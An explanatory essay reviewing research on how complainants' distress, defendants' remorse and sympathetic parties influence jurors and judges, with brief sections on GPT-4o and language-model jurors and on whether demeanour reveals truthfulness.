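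This is weak evidence that men are an exception. With about 40 students in each group, the experiment would have failed to detect a true effect of d = 0.3 roughly three times out of four. In *Mock Juror Perceptions*, the victim's gender made no significant difference. However, that study concerned rape, so the results could differ because of the crime just as easily as because of the experiment's small sample.

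Bosma and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the victim's sex from that of the type of crime. Their 335 participants read a statement by a man or woman who had suffered a sexual or physical assault and who expressed either anger or sadness. The emotion significantly affected the victim's credibility only in the cases of physical violence. This may not contradict the research on rape, because the study compared anger with sadness rather than distress with calm, and readers may accept both anger and sadness as normal reactions to rape. The statement was also a victim impact statement, which describes the harm a crime has caused, so readers may have had less reason to doubt that the crime took place.

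### Telling jurors what to expect

If jurors penalise calm complainants because they expect tears, correcting their expectations should help. Ellison's *Complainant credibility and general expert witness testimony in rape trials* describes mock trials that tested this. In some, a judge told the jurors that victims can show very different emotions, may delay reporting a rape and may not resist physically. The judge's wording followed the balanced tone the Court of Appeal had approved in *R v Doody* (2008). In other trials, a clinical psychologist who had counselled rape survivors gave the jurors the same information as a prosecution witness, and the defence cross-examined her.

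Jurors who received this guidance from either the judge or the expert were less likely to hold a calm demeanour against the complainant. But this finding concerns only how jurors reasoned about demeanour, and they could still acquit for another reason.

The preregistered 2023 experiment found no effect of the judge's instructions. This fits the compassion account, because a juror can accept that many victims stay calm and still feel more compassion for one who weeps. But it does not refute the expectancy account, because participants may not have believed the instructions, or may have forgotten them by the time they judged the complainant.

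The effect in that experiment was also too small for anyone to detect a reduction in it. If distress raises ratings of guilt by 0.17, instructions that halved its influence would reduce that difference by less than 0.09. An experiment that divided jurors into an instructed and an uninstructed group would need roughly 17,000 jurors to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction.

*The Impact of Rape Myth Education on Jury Decision-Making* (2024) is a systematic review of eight studies of guidance meant to correct jurors' false beliefs about rape, including judges' directions, expert testimony and statements from complainants. The review found some evidence that education can affect decisions, but the results were mixed and many of the studies had design weaknesses. Most of the guidance covered several false beliefs at once, so even a clear change in verdicts would not show that jurors had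 stopped penalising complainants for appearing calm.

Experimenters should also report how credible jurors find distressed complainants. Jurors who learn that demeanour is unreliable might believe calm women more or weeping women less. Either change would reduce the gap between the two groups, but the second would leave calm complainants no better off, as seems to have happened in Dahl's juries.

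## Defendants who show remorse

Unlike a complainant's tears, which fit her testimony, a defendant's tears can seem to contradict his. Suppose the woman's business partner is now on trial for theft and denies taking the money. If he cries while talking about her lost savings, one juror may think he is kind, while another may think he is ashamed of having robbed her.

Remorse is hard to study separately from argument because it implies a claim about what the defendant did. *The 'emotional defendant effect'* (Van Doorn and Kunst, 2025) describes remorse as the discomfort of feeling sorry for a morally offensive act and taking responsibility for it. Jurors may therefore take a remorseful look to mean "I did it", whatever the defendant says. An experimenter who adds remorse to a defendant's testimony may change the defendant's argument as well as his manner.

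After a conviction, remorse can count in the offender's favour. State courts in the United States have treated it as a factor in sentencing, according to *Silence and Remorselessness*, an article in the *Albany Law Review*. The usual reasoning is that an offender who suffers over what he did has begun to reform and is less likely to do it again. A judge who shortens a sentence because of remorse may be applying the law correctly. In a civil case, by contrast, compensation should match the victim's loss, which does not depend on the defendant's remorse.

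### Calm and emotional defendants

Van Doorn and Kunst reviewed 32 experiments on defendants' emotions. They did not calculate an average effect, so their review has no overall figure to compare with the one from the meta-analysis on rape complainants. Students took part in 23 of the experiments, and only six clearly had at least 50 participants in each condition.

Several experiments varied how upset the defendant was, not how remorseful. In *Influencing jurors' perceptions of guilt* (1995), Salekin, Ogloff and colleagues gave 175 Canadian students videotaped testimony and transcript excerpts from a second-degree murder case. The defendant, a man or a woman, spoke in a flat tone, cried moderately, or cried excessively. Emotion did not reliably affect how guilty the man seemed, but the woman seemed guiltier when she spoke in a flat tone than when she cried moderately. Salekin and colleagues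 say that excessive crying also made her seem guiltier, whereas Van Doorn and Kunst report that only the flat tone did.

Heath and colleagues (2004) and Douglass and colleagues (2016) each ran two similar experiments, also with students and murder cases. The table separates the three kinds of judgment they collected.

| Experiment | Students | Guilty or not guilty | Rating of guilt or confidence in the verdict | Sentence |
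|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salekin and colleagues | 175 | No effect | Higher for the flat woman | No effect |
| Heath and colleagues, first | 178 | No effect | Higher with low than with moderate emotion | No effect |
| Heath and colleagues, second | 286 | No effect | No effect | Longer with low emotion |
| Douglass and colleagues, first | 60 | Not measured | Higher for the flat suspect if students expected emotion | No effect |
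| Douglass and colleagues, second | 147 | More guilty verdicts for the flat suspect | No effect | Not measured |

Five of these 13 results were significant, when chance alone would produce fewer than one, and all five were unfavorable to the emotionally flat defendant. Appearing flat therefore probably does a defendant some harm in a murder case. But the effect did not appear consistently on the same measures, and it changed verdicts in only one of the four experiments that collected them.

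In the second Douglass experiment, participants read police testimony that the suspect had been flat or emotional, or no testimony about his demeanour. The flat description increased guilty verdicts, but the emotional one did not reduce them compared with no testimony about demeanour. Being calm seems to hurt a defendant more than being upset helps him, as with the complainant in the Norwegian videos.

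But calm isn't always a disadvantage. In experiments by DeCelles and colleagues (2021), among the largest in the review, participants read about someone who denied an accusation such as armed robbery. They thought the accused was more likely to be guilty if he denied it angrily rather than calmly, because anger made him seem less authentic and trustworthy. People may expect a murder defendant to look upset because someone has died, but not expect this of a man who says he was nowhere near a robbery.

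The strength of the evidence may matter too. Hendry and colleagues (1989) gave 120 students a case about cheating in an exam, with evidence that favoured conviction, favoured acquittal or was balanced. An anxious defendant seemed guiltier than a calm one only when the evidence favoured acquittal. Perhaps his anxiety added nothing when the evidence already pointed to guilt.

### Remorse as an admission

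Only five experiments in the review tested how remorse itself affects judgments of guilt. In two of them, about nine in ten participants or more found the defendant guilty, so remorse could hardly have increased the share of guilty verdicts.

Jehle and colleagues (2009) tested the idea of an implied admission most directly. They had 188 students watch a defendant in a homicide case who excused the killing, justified it, denied it or gave no explanation, and who looked either remorseful or remorseless. Remorse led to more guilty verdicts when he gave no explanation and fewer when he denied the crime. Without an explanation, jurors may treat his sorrow as his account of what happened, whereas after a denial they can take it for sympathy with the victim.

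Niedermeier and colleagues (2001) used a case about the distribution of HIV-tainted blood. In their first experiment, 362 students saw a remorseful defendant as guiltier than a cold one, but only when the researchers had designed the charge to seem fair. The effect held for individual jurors and for juries that had deliberated for up to 45 minutes. In Dahl's juries, by contrast, discussion greatly reduced the influence of a complainant's emotion. Jurors may find it easier to justify their view to each other by treating remorse as a near-admission of guilt than by pointing out that a complainant looked upset.

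In the second experiment, remorse made a male medical director seem guiltier and a male junior doctor seem less guilty. If remorse worked only as an admission, it should have made both seem guiltier. Participants may have assumed that the director had made the decision and that the junior doctor was sorry about something his superiors had done, but the experiment did not test this.

Van Doorn and Kunst conclude from these results that remorse tends to make a guilty verdict more likely. That is true of some defendants, but remorse helped others in both Jehle's experiment and Niedermeier's second one. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) found a similar split among language models that simulate jurors, with some treating remorse as a reason for leniency and others as an admission of guilt.

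### Damages

In *The effects of defendant remorse on mock juror decisions*, Bornstein, Rung and Miller (2002) asked participants in two experiments how much a doctor should pay in a malpractice case. One group learned that he had expressed remorse both at the time of the incident and at trial, a second that he had done so only at trial, and a third that he had explicitly shown no remorse. A fourth group heard nothing about remorse.

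The doctor had to pay the most when he had expressed remorse at the time of the incident. This happened whether the patient's widowed spouse or a surviving patient sued. When a surviving patient sued, the effect was larger for more severe injuries.

The timing suggests that participants treated early remorse as evidence. A doctor who apologises before anyone has sued him speaks against his own interest, like the accountant who admitted approving the transfers. By the trial, he has a lawyer and a reason to look contrite. Early remorse therefore adds a fact about the case as well as changing the doctor's manner, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of manner.

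The doctor's early remorse raised the damages, which is still odd because the patient's loss was the same in every version. His remorse may have removed doubts about his fault that would otherwise have led participants to reduce the award. Participants may also have been using the award to punish him.

### Sentences

Van Doorn and Kunst found 11 experiments on remorse and sentencing, of which five reported a significant effect. The type of crime explains much of the difference in results. None of the five experiments on rape or sexual assault found a significant effect, but five of the other six did. In four of those five, remorse led to a lighter sentence.

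Lo and colleagues (2016) came closest to testing manner alone. They played 124 students in Hong Kong a recording of an offender in a manslaughter case. One version had neutral words in a neutral tone, another had remorseful words in a neutral tone, and the third had neutral words in a remorseful tone. Students who heard the remorseful tone gave shorter sentences than those who heard either version in a neutral tone. The size of the effect is uncertain because only about 40 students heard each version, but wording cannot explain the difference between the two versions with neutral words.

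Discussion may reduce this kind of leniency. Rumsey (1976) had 96 students recommend a sentence for negligent homicide before and after they discussed the case. Remorse shortened the sentences they recommended beforehand but made no significant difference afterwards. If discussion weakens sympathy but jurors still treat remorse as an implied admission, as Niedermeier's juries suggest, experiments on people who decide alone will overstate how much remorse helps defendants. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from two experiments with different crimes and different questions.

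Corwin, Cramer and colleagues (2012), in *Defendant Remorse, Need for Affect, and Juror Sentencing Decisions*, found the exception to the pattern. They told 184 American students that a jury had convicted a man of killing a shop attendant during a robbery, and asked them to choose between death and life in prison without parole. In the remorseful version of his speech, the defendant apologised for the loss of life and the pain he had caused. In the other version, he apologised only to his own family and regretted the opportunities he had missed. While the judge then instructed the jury, the defendant either cried and hung his head or looked around, passed notes to his lawyer and smiled.

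The defendant's behaviour, but not his words, affected how remorseful he seemed. Students rated him 4.00 out of 5 for remorse when he cried and 3.34 when he smiled (d ≈ 0.56). His behaviour alone did not affect the sentence, but students gave harsher sentences when his words and behaviour matched, whether both were remorseful or neither was.

Corwin and colleagues suggest that a matching apology and tears looked staged. Their own ratings don't support this, because the combination did not make the defendant seem less remorseful than his words and behaviour would separately predict. Staging also can't explain why students were harsh when neither his words nor his behaviour showed remorse. They also suggest that remorse confirmed his guilt. The students knew that a jury had already convicted him, but some may still have had doubts, and a juror with doubts has a good reason to avoid the death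 penalty.

Chance explains the pattern at least as well. Only 41 students chose death, spread over four versions of the video, so a few different votes could have changed the pattern. Students chose life 80% of the time after the unremorseful speech and 75% after the remorseful one, and with about 90 students in each group, chance could easily produce that gap. Corwin and colleagues suggest that capital defendants might do best to look remorseful and avoid apologising, but the evidence is far too weak to support that.

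In *Defendant Remorse and Publicity in Capital Trials*, Tallon and colleagues (2015) studied 100 members of the public who were willing to consider the death penalty. Participants saw a murderer apologise either while sobbing or in a flat tone. Those who saw him sob thought better of him, and participants who thought better of him were less likely to choose death. As with the angry prosecutors, the link between opinion and sentence is only a correlation, and Van Doorn and Kunst could find no report of a direct effect of the murderer's behaviour on the sentence.

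A defendant who denies the charge has to decide whether to show remorse before he knows the verdict. Suppose, with invented figures, that he has a 50% chance of conviction and would get ten years, so his expected sentence is five years. If looking remorseful raises the chance of conviction to 60% but cuts the sentence to eight years, his expected sentence falls slightly, to 4.8 years. If it raises the chance to 65%, his expected sentence rises to 5.2 years and he would do better to stay composed. Greberman and Berryessa (2025) call remorse a double-edged sword, and add that expressing it can also lose a defendant his appeal. Van Oorschot, Mascini and Weenink (2017) likewise found that defendants in a Dutch criminal court had to balance legal demands against moral ones when they expressed remorse.

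### What capital jurors remembered

In American capital trials, jurors usually decide guilt first and the sentence in a separate phase. A defendant who has spent weeks denying the murder may then have to persuade the same jurors that he is sorry for it. Researchers for the Capital Jury Project, a nationwide study, interviewed people who had served on such juries. Garvey (2000), in *Emotional Economy of Capital Sentencing*, used the project's interviews with 187 South Carolina jurors, which covered the defendant, the victim, the judge's instructions and the deliberations.

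*But Was He Sorry?* (Eisenberg, Garvey and Wells, 1998) found that jurors' beliefs about remorse correlated with the sentences they imposed (quoted in *Silence and Remorselessness*). Jurors who thought the defendant was sorry tended to choose a life sentence. In another 1998 article on the project, Garvey found that only a history of violence and predictions of future danger mattered more to jurors than remorse did. Those predictions may depend partly on whether the defendant seemed sorry.

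Capital jurors seem to have looked for remorse mainly in the defendant's behaviour in court. Scott Sundby found in 1998 that they expected visible emotion and took its absence as arrogance, nonchalance or a lack of remorse. If a defendant sat still on his lawyer's advice, they could easily have counted that against him.

These jurors decided whether a real person would die, unlike students watching a five-minute video. *Perception of Remorse by Mock Jurors in a Capital Murder Trial*, a commentary on Corwin's experiment, raises this difference as a problem for mock-jury research. But the jurors were interviewed after the verdict, when those who had condemned a defendant had a reason to remember him as cold.

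An invented example shows how much changes in jurors' memories could matter. Suppose 100 jurors voted for life and 100 for death, 40 in each group thought at the time that the defendant was sorry, and remorse made no difference to their votes. By the time of the interview, half of the 40 who voted for death remember him as unrepentant. The interviewer then finds that 67% of the jurors who remember remorse voted for life (40 out of 60), compared with 43% of the rest (60 out of 140).

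Almost half of capital jurors believed they knew the right punishment before the sentencing phase began, according to Williams (2021), in *Empirical Studies Summaries*. A juror who has already decided on death may see no emotion in a defendant who looks grief-stricken to another juror.

The crime itself can also affect both judgments. Jurors who have seen photographs of a prolonged and brutal killing are more likely to want the killer executed, and may find it harder to believe that he is sorry, even if his manner in court is the same as that of a man who fired one shot in a panic.

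The researchers' choice of trials also limits the findings. They selected cases so that about half had ended in a death sentence, then chose jurors at random from each one, 1,198 in all (Foglia, 2023). This let them compare death cases with life cases, but the share of unremorseful defendants sentenced to death in the sample may not match the share in all capital trials. Jurors from the same trial also watched the same defendant, so the 1,198 interviews amount to far fewer independent tests of remorse.

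Even if jurors spared some defendants because they believed them remorseful, that belief may have come from something other than demeanor, such as turning themselves in, confessing early or writing to the victim's family. The interviews are good evidence that capital jurors care about remorse, but they cannot show how many death sentences a different demeanor would have prevented.

### Defendants who show little emotion

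A defendant can be sorry and still look blank. He may be suppressing his feelings to stay composed, or the courtroom may intimidate him. Van Doorn and Kunst note that some offenders are traumatised by their own crimes. A guest interviewed by WPR pointed out that remorse also takes time to develop and may not be present by the time of the trial.

Psychiatric medication can flatten expression as well. In *Riggins v. Nevada* (1992), the US Supreme Court overturned the murder conviction of a man whom the state had forced to take an antipsychotic drug during his trial. Justice Kennedy wrote in a concurrence that such drugs can prevent a defendant from showing remorse or compassion, and that in a capital case this may determine whether he is sentenced to death.

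Suppose that 30% of offenders who are sorry show little emotion, compared with 60% of those who are not. A juror who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an offender is sorry should lower that to 33% if he shows little emotion. But if the offender is taking a drug that makes 80% of both groups show little emotion, she should stay at 50%. A juror who doesn't know about the drug will wrongly lower her estimate.

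Cultural differences can cause similar mistakes. Corwin and colleagues had their actor look down to show remorse and keep eye contact to show a lack of it. Anyone who reads eye contact this way might wrongly see remorse in a defendant who learned as a child to lower his eyes before authority, and miss real remorse in one who learned that honest people look others in the eye. None of the 32 experiments that Van Doorn and Kunst reviewed varied the defendant's culture or gave him a psychiatric diagnosis, so they don't show how large either problem is.

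Telling jurors what to expect might make them less likely to hold a flat demeanor against a defendant. In the first Douglass experiment, students rated the flat suspect guiltier than the emotional one only when the researchers had led them to expect emotion. The experiment had just 60 participants, but it suggests that a psychiatrist could help a medicated defendant by explaining the medication to the jury. A defendant who is simply reserved would have no diagnosis to offer as an explanation.

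## Professional judges and sympathetic parties

US federal judges swear to "administer justice without respect to persons", and most judges say they can put their feelings about a party aside. When senators asked Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, whether a judge should ever rely on feelings in a close case, she answered that "it's law all the way down". In *Heart Versus Head* (2015), Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie tested such claims on about 1,800 US and Canadian judges.

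These experiments and the ones that followed varied who the party was, not what emotion the party displayed. A judge might read about a dying man or a violent one, but she never saw either man cry. The results can show that a judge's feelings about a person affect her rulings, but not that the person could get the same result by crying. Norwegian judges' ratings of a distressed complainant provide more direct evidence about emotional display.

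### Paired cases

Between 2008 and 2013, Wistrich and colleagues handed out questionnaires at 18 training sessions for judges. Each judge answered anonymously and read only one version of each one-page case. In the largest experiment, 508 judges had to decide whether a Peruvian man who had pasted a forged American visa into his genuine passport had forged an identification document.

Half the judges read that a drug cartel had hired the man to track down someone who had stolen its money. The other half read that he was a father hoping to earn enough for his nine-year-old daughter's liver transplant. His motive has no bearing on the legal question, but 60% of judges ruled against the man hired by the cartel and 44% against the father.

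The table shows the share of judges who ruled for the party in this experiment and four others.

| Question | More sympathetic party | Less sympathetic party | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is pasting a forged visa into a real passport forgery of an identification document? | Father of a sick child: 56% | Cartel's hired man: 40% | 16 |
| Can a doctor's statement obtained after an arrest excuse marijuana possession? | Accountant dying of bone cancer: 84% | Unemployed 19-year-old with mild seizures and a criminal record: 54% | 30 |
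| Is it unconstitutional to strip-search everyone who enters a jail? | Student arrested at a protest: 84% | Armed robber: 50% | 34 |
| Should bankruptcy cancel a debt that the debtor knew he or she couldn't repay? | Debtor who visited a sick mother: 52% | Debtor who went on a spring-break trip: 32% | 20 |
| Was it unlawful to drug-test a ferry terminal's janitor? | Janitor with marijuana: 56% | Janitor with heroin: 45% | 11 |

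In a sixth experiment, state judges set punitive damages against a man who had poisoned a lake. The median award was $1 million when he lived in the judge's own state and $1.5 million when he lived in another. The difference looks more like group loyalty than sympathy.

If judges' inclination to rule for a party follows a bell-shaped curve, the gaps in the table correspond to a d of roughly 0.3 to 1.0. That is larger than the effect of about 0.2 that a complainant's distress probably has on mock jurors. But Wistrich and colleagues changed several facts about a person at once, made the contrast extreme, and mostly chose questions on which the law was unclear. They expect smaller effects in ordinary cases and suspect that jurors would be swayed more than judges, but they did not test jurors on these cases.

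Two of the experiments produced the expected effect only after Wistrich and colleagues revised them. The first judges to read about the janitor treated heroin and marijuana alike, so the researchers raised the value of the heroin from $4,000 to $15,000 and added a list of contacts at a local high school. The gap was 14 points and statistically significant when that first group was excluded, but only marginally significant (p = 0.08) when it was included. An early version of the strip-search case used a nun arrested at an antiwar protest instead of a student. Of the Ohio appellate judges who read it, 48% sided with the nun and 63% with the robber, though chance could explain the difference. Wistrich and colleagues suspected the politics of the protest had interfered. They may be right, but revising a case after a disappointing result tends to produce a larger gap than a first attempt would.

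### Why the party might matter

Wistrich and colleagues doubt that the judges favoured anyone deliberately. They think a judge who wants a party to win finds that party's legal arguments more convincing, without noticing why. The experiments can't confirm this, because nobody measured how much sympathy the judges felt. Quintilian had a similar theory about emotion and belief.

A judge might also treat the party as an example of the people a ruling will affect. The man with cancer shows how harsh it would be to reject a doctor's statement because it came late. The 19-year-old shows how people could abuse a lenient rule by finding a doctor only after the police catch them. Both concerns are legitimate, and a judge can weigh them without pitying anyone. But she would be wrong to consider only the example in front of her.

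The strip-search experiment gives this explanation some support. Among judges who read that the plaintiff was suing on behalf of everyone in the same position, support for the student fell from 84% to 65%, while support for the robber stayed at about 50%. Thinking about other prisoners seems to have reduced the student's advantage, though the change in the gap was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Judges who want to guard against sympathy could ask themselves how they would rule for a less appealing party.

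In *Why Choose?*, Maroney accepts that liking or disliking a party can sway legal rulings, but objects that "heart versus head" is a false choice. In her view, the experiments show little about the wider influence of judges' emotions.

These experiments also provide little support for Wistrich and colleagues' advice that lawyers make their arguments emotionally appealing as well as logical, because no judge saw the same client represented by both a passionate lawyer and a dry one. A judge may pity a dying man and still resent a lawyer who sobs over him. In an earlier paper, the same researchers suggested that judges hear so many apologies that they may get used to them or even react cynically.

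### Experience and specialisation

Experience as a judge did not appear to reduce the effect of sympathy. The gap in how judges treated the two Peruvian defendants was 16 points among experienced judges and 13 among new ones, a difference that chance easily explains. The bankruptcy case went to 201 bankruptcy judges, more than half of those in the country, who regularly decide whether to cancel debts. They still favoured the debtor with the sick mother by 20 points. Wistrich and colleagues concede that the reason for the trip might be relevant in this case, since a person caring for a parent may seem less likely to have meant to cheat the bank.

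The marijuana case produced one apparent exception. Canadian judges who specialised in criminal trials ruled for the two defendants at almost the same rate, 76% and 74%. Only 36 of them answered, so the result is compatible with a true gap of 30 points. New York's criminal court judges, who were also specialists, had a gap of 43 points.

Legal duty may still have restrained many of these judges. A 16-point gap requires only about one judge in six to rule differently for the father than for the cartel's man, so the rest could have ruled the same way for both.

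### A war crimes appeal

Judges who read only one page have little law to work with and little time to notice their own reactions. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 American federal judges a more realistic task. Each had 55 minutes to decide an appeal before an international tribunal, using both sides' briefs, a statement of agreed facts, the trial judgment, the tribunal's statute and an earlier decision.

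The defendant was a general who had supplied an armed group in Bosnia knowing that it was murdering civilians. His help was not "specifically directed" at those crimes, and the judges had to decide whether aiding and abetting requires that it be. Each judge received one of two earlier decisions at random, either one that favoured this requirement or one that rejected it.

Spamann and Klöhn also varied which general was the defendant. Ante Horvat was a Croat who later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Borislav Vuković was a Serb nationalist who had mocked the tribunal and said he regretted only that too few of Serbia's enemies had died. The judges upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant.

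This experiment varied a little more than the party's identity. Horvat's brief reported his "deep regret" at the bloodshed while denying responsibility for the crimes. Jehle's mock jurors also convicted less often when a defendant combined remorse with a denial. But the judges only read about Horvat's regret in his lawyers' brief, so the experiment did not test how a remorseful face or voice would affect them.

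Spamann and Klöhn report that the judges' written reasons never mentioned the defendants' characteristics. Their *Online Appendix* contains one near exception, from a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction and dismissed "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". Otherwise the judges wrote about precedent, the statute and policy. An appeal court that read only these reasons could not have detected the influence of sympathy.

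The 45-point gap is less reliable than it looks. Seven of the 17 judges who had Horvat's case upheld his conviction, which implies that about 13 of 15 upheld Vuković's. Two of the judges recorded as reversing Horvat's conviction wrote reasons for upholding it, so they probably entered the wrong decision. Correcting those two would narrow the gap by 12 points, while correcting a similar error in Vuković's case would widen it again by 7. With so few judges, a gap had to be about 35 points or more to be statistically significant, even if the true effect was smaller.

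Larger studies have found smaller effects. In *Are there Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging*, Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues (2020) gave the same case to 299 judges from seven countries and found a gap of only nine points between the defendants (p = 0.06). The 299 include 29 American judges from the original experiment. If the gap among those 29 was still about 45 points, the gap among the other 270 was only about 5. The estimated effect of precedent was also smaller than nine points, at five or six.

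In a preregistered experiment, *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy mattered, and at best weak evidence that the law did. An experiment of this size could easily miss a 20-point gap, but the result makes a 45-point gap look even less typical.

Judges who have a full set of briefs and nearly an hour to think are probably swayed less by sympathy than the original war crimes experiment suggested. They may also be swayed less than judges who read one-page cases, but the legal questions differed too much to attribute any difference to the extra time.

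### The same appeal before GPT-4o

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the war crimes appeal to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Precedent strongly affected its decisions, but the sympathetic portrayal of the defendant did not. The American judges showed the opposite pattern.

Law students showed the same pattern as the model. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared 91 students at elite American law schools with 31 federal judges. The students followed the law rather than their sympathies, while the judges did the opposite. Experience on the bench may make judges more willing to depart from a weak precedent when following it would lead to a result they dislike, which could let sympathy influence their decisions more.

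According to a *Washington Post* piece excerpted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the difference between judges and the model could reflect either human fallibility or human wisdom. The difference is harder to defend as wisdom in this appeal because the defendant's regret, though it could properly affect his sentence, has nothing to do with whether aiding and abetting requires specific direction.

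Both comparisons rely on the same small group of American judges, and the gap between defendants was far smaller in the seven-country study. Repeated runs of GPT-4o also aren't independent in the way that different judges' decisions are. They measure one model's tendencies precisely but reveal little about other models, including its successors. The experiment had been public for years, and Spamann and Klöhn had based it on a real appeal, so GPT-4o's training data may have included discussions of either one.

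### Voices and briefs at the Supreme Court

Experiments on hypothetical parties leave out the advocate's manner, but the records of real courts preserve it. Chen, Halberstam and Yu studied advocates' voices at the US Supreme Court, and Black and colleagues (2016) studied emotional language in briefs submitted there. The justices' decisions in these cases had real consequences. But voices and emotional styles were not randomly assigned, so a link between manner and outcome may not mean that manner affected the decision.

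Advocates who save their heated pleas for weak cases, as Quintilian advised, would create such a link. Suppose, with invented figures, that strong cases win 70% of the time and weak ones 30%, regardless of the advocate's manner. If 70 of 100 calm advocates have strong cases but only 30 of 100 heated ones do, the calm advocates will win 58 cases and the heated ones 42, a 16-point gap due entirely to the strength of their cases.

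The effect of a lawyer's voice is hard to separate from the strength of the case, partly because clients choose their lawyers. A client with a strong case may find it easier to hire an experienced specialist, who will probably sound different from a lawyer making a first appearance. The strength of the case can also change how the same lawyer sounds. An advocate who expects to lose may speak less steadily, and the justices have usually read the briefs before he begins.

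Comparing one lawyer's performances across several cases removes fixed differences between lawyers, but not differences between cases. Comparing the votes of justices who heard the same argument holds both the lawyer and the case constant. This can show whether some justices respond to a voice more than others do, but it would miss any effect the voice has on all of them equally.

A brief about a murder will contain more emotional words than one about a tax deduction, however restrained its author is. Researchers can control for subject matter by comparing the two sides' briefs in the same case, but the side with less law in its favour may write more about suffering and injustice. If the more emotional brief loses, the justices may have disliked its tone or found its legal argument weaker. The side bringing the appeal also has an advantage, because the Court reverses most of the decisions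 it agrees to review. If appellants tend to write in a different tone from their opponents, researchers have to separate that advantage from any effect of the wording.

Statistical controls can account for differences that researchers measure, such as the lawyer's experience or the type of case. The strength of the legal argument is much harder to measure, especially when the justices disagree about it. An experiment like those on attorneys' anger could avoid this problem by giving judges the same legal argument in a restrained brief and an emotional one, provided the emotional version added no new facts.

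## Whether manner says anything about truth

Whether judges are wrong to be swayed by tears depends on how reliably tears indicate that someone is telling the truth. Courts have long assumed that a witness's manner, which lawyers call demeanour, is useful evidence of honesty.

### The legal case for watching witnesses

In *Mattox v. United States* (1895), the US Supreme Court said that defendants have a right to confront the witnesses against them partly so that jurors can look at a witness and judge from his demeanour whether to believe him. Wellborn (1991), in *Demeanor*, finds the same assumption behind the general requirement of live testimony and the rule against hearsay.

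The assumption also supports appellate deference, the practice by which appeal courts usually accept the findings of the court that saw the witnesses. In a Scottish appeal of 1919, Lord Shaw wrote that a witness's hesitation, or even "the turns of an eyelid", can leave an impression that a printed page cannot repeat. In *Would you believe it?*, a speech he gave as a UK Supreme Court justice, Leggatt (2022) agrees that people form such impressions but denies that those impressions are a reliable guide to honesty. Before he spoke, 85% of an audience of about 200 said that demeanour may offer important information about whether a witness is honest.

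Some courts let jurors consider the demeanour of people who never testify. *Judging Demeanor* (Brennan-Marquez and Simon-Kerr, 2025) describes the joint trial of Carlos Ruiz and Yaritza Delacruz, a couple charged with trafficking heroin from the apartment they shared. The jurors asked whether they could consider the defendants' body language, and the judge replied that it was not evidence but that they could consider what they had observed. An hour later they convicted Ruiz and acquitted Delacruz. A Massachusetts appeal court upheld the conviction. Nobody can know whether body language affected the verdicts, but it could not have helped the jurors assess the defendants' testimony, because neither defendant testified.

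### How well people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. They were right 54% of the time on average, and guessing would give 50%. They accepted about 61% of true statements and rejected about 48% of false ones.

These figures give a likelihood ratio, which measures how far a sign should change a judge's mind. People would accept about 61 of 100 true statements and 52 of 100 false ones, so a true statement is only about 1.2 times as likely as a false one to seem honest. A judge who starts at even odds should put the chance that a witness is telling the truth at 54% if he seems honest and 45% if he does not.

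Leggatt concludes that giving demeanour any weight is irrational, although strictly even weak evidence deserves a little. If a witness's apparent honesty should raise a judge's estimate that the witness is truthful from 50% to 54%, a judge who ignores it is off by 4 points, while one who raises her estimate to 75% is off by 21. Ignoring demeanour may therefore be the better policy for anyone inclined to overrate it.

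Even a ratio of 1.2 overstates how well manner indicates truth, because most of the judges also heard what the speakers said. Judges who watched silent video were right about 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Those who read transcripts did about as well as those who both saw and heard the speaker.

Experience doesn't seem to help. In 20 comparisons, experts such as police officers, judges and psychiatrists were no more accurate than other people. Individuals don't seem to differ much in ability either. In a second analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which Leggatt describes, the gap between the most and least accurate people averaged 44.38 percentage points, compared with the 44.18 that luck alone would produce.

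Wellborn doubts that demeanour is more useful at a trial than in a laboratory where students tell small lies. A defender of demeanour can object that the two settings differ, and Wellborn lists four differences: jurors hear other evidence, lawyers cross-examine the witnesses, jurors deliberate, and witnesses prepare. He doubts that any of these helps. Cross-examination can make an honest but timid witness look dishonest, just as Othello mistakes Desdemona's distress at his accusation for a sign of guilt.

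The evidence on whether high stakes make lies easier to detect is mixed. In experiments that varied speakers' motivation, Bond and DePaulo found that lies were slightly easier to detect when speakers badly wanted to be believed (d = 0.17). A broader comparison between studies did not show this advantage, but it did show that motivated speakers looked less honest. On silent video, people believed 47% of them, compared with 54% of unmotivated speakers. Experimenters cannot threaten liars with prison, so nobody knows the accuracy rate in real trials, but these results give little reason to expect it to be much higher than in the laboratory.

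People judged truthfulness somewhat better when they had already seen the speaker, scoring 56% instead of 52%. This fits Cicero's attack on Calidius, whose calm was revealing only to listeners who knew how he usually spoke. Jurors seldom know how a witness usually behaves.

Honest witnesses can also be wrong, and their manner seems no better at revealing that. Wellborn reviews a 1979 experiment in which Wells, Lindsay and Ferguson staged a theft 127 times, each time before one witness. Mock jurors then watched the cross-examination of 24 witnesses who had identified the right person and 18 who had not. The jurors believed the mistaken witnesses as often as the accurate ones, and their belief depended mainly on how confident the witness seemed.

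### People who look honest

*Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) examines two explanations for such poor results: people may look for the wrong signs, or there may be few good signs to find. People tend to suspect those who seem incompetent. The correlation between that impression and judgments of lying was 0.59. An accountant who hesitates out of reluctance may therefore seem incompetent and be suspected of lying.

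But better advice about what to look for might not help much. When DePaulo and colleagues examined 158 possible signs of deception in 2003, they found only weak links with lying or none. Almost two-thirds of people in a survey covering 75 countries said that liars avoid eye contact, but the correlation between avoiding eye contact and lying was close to zero.

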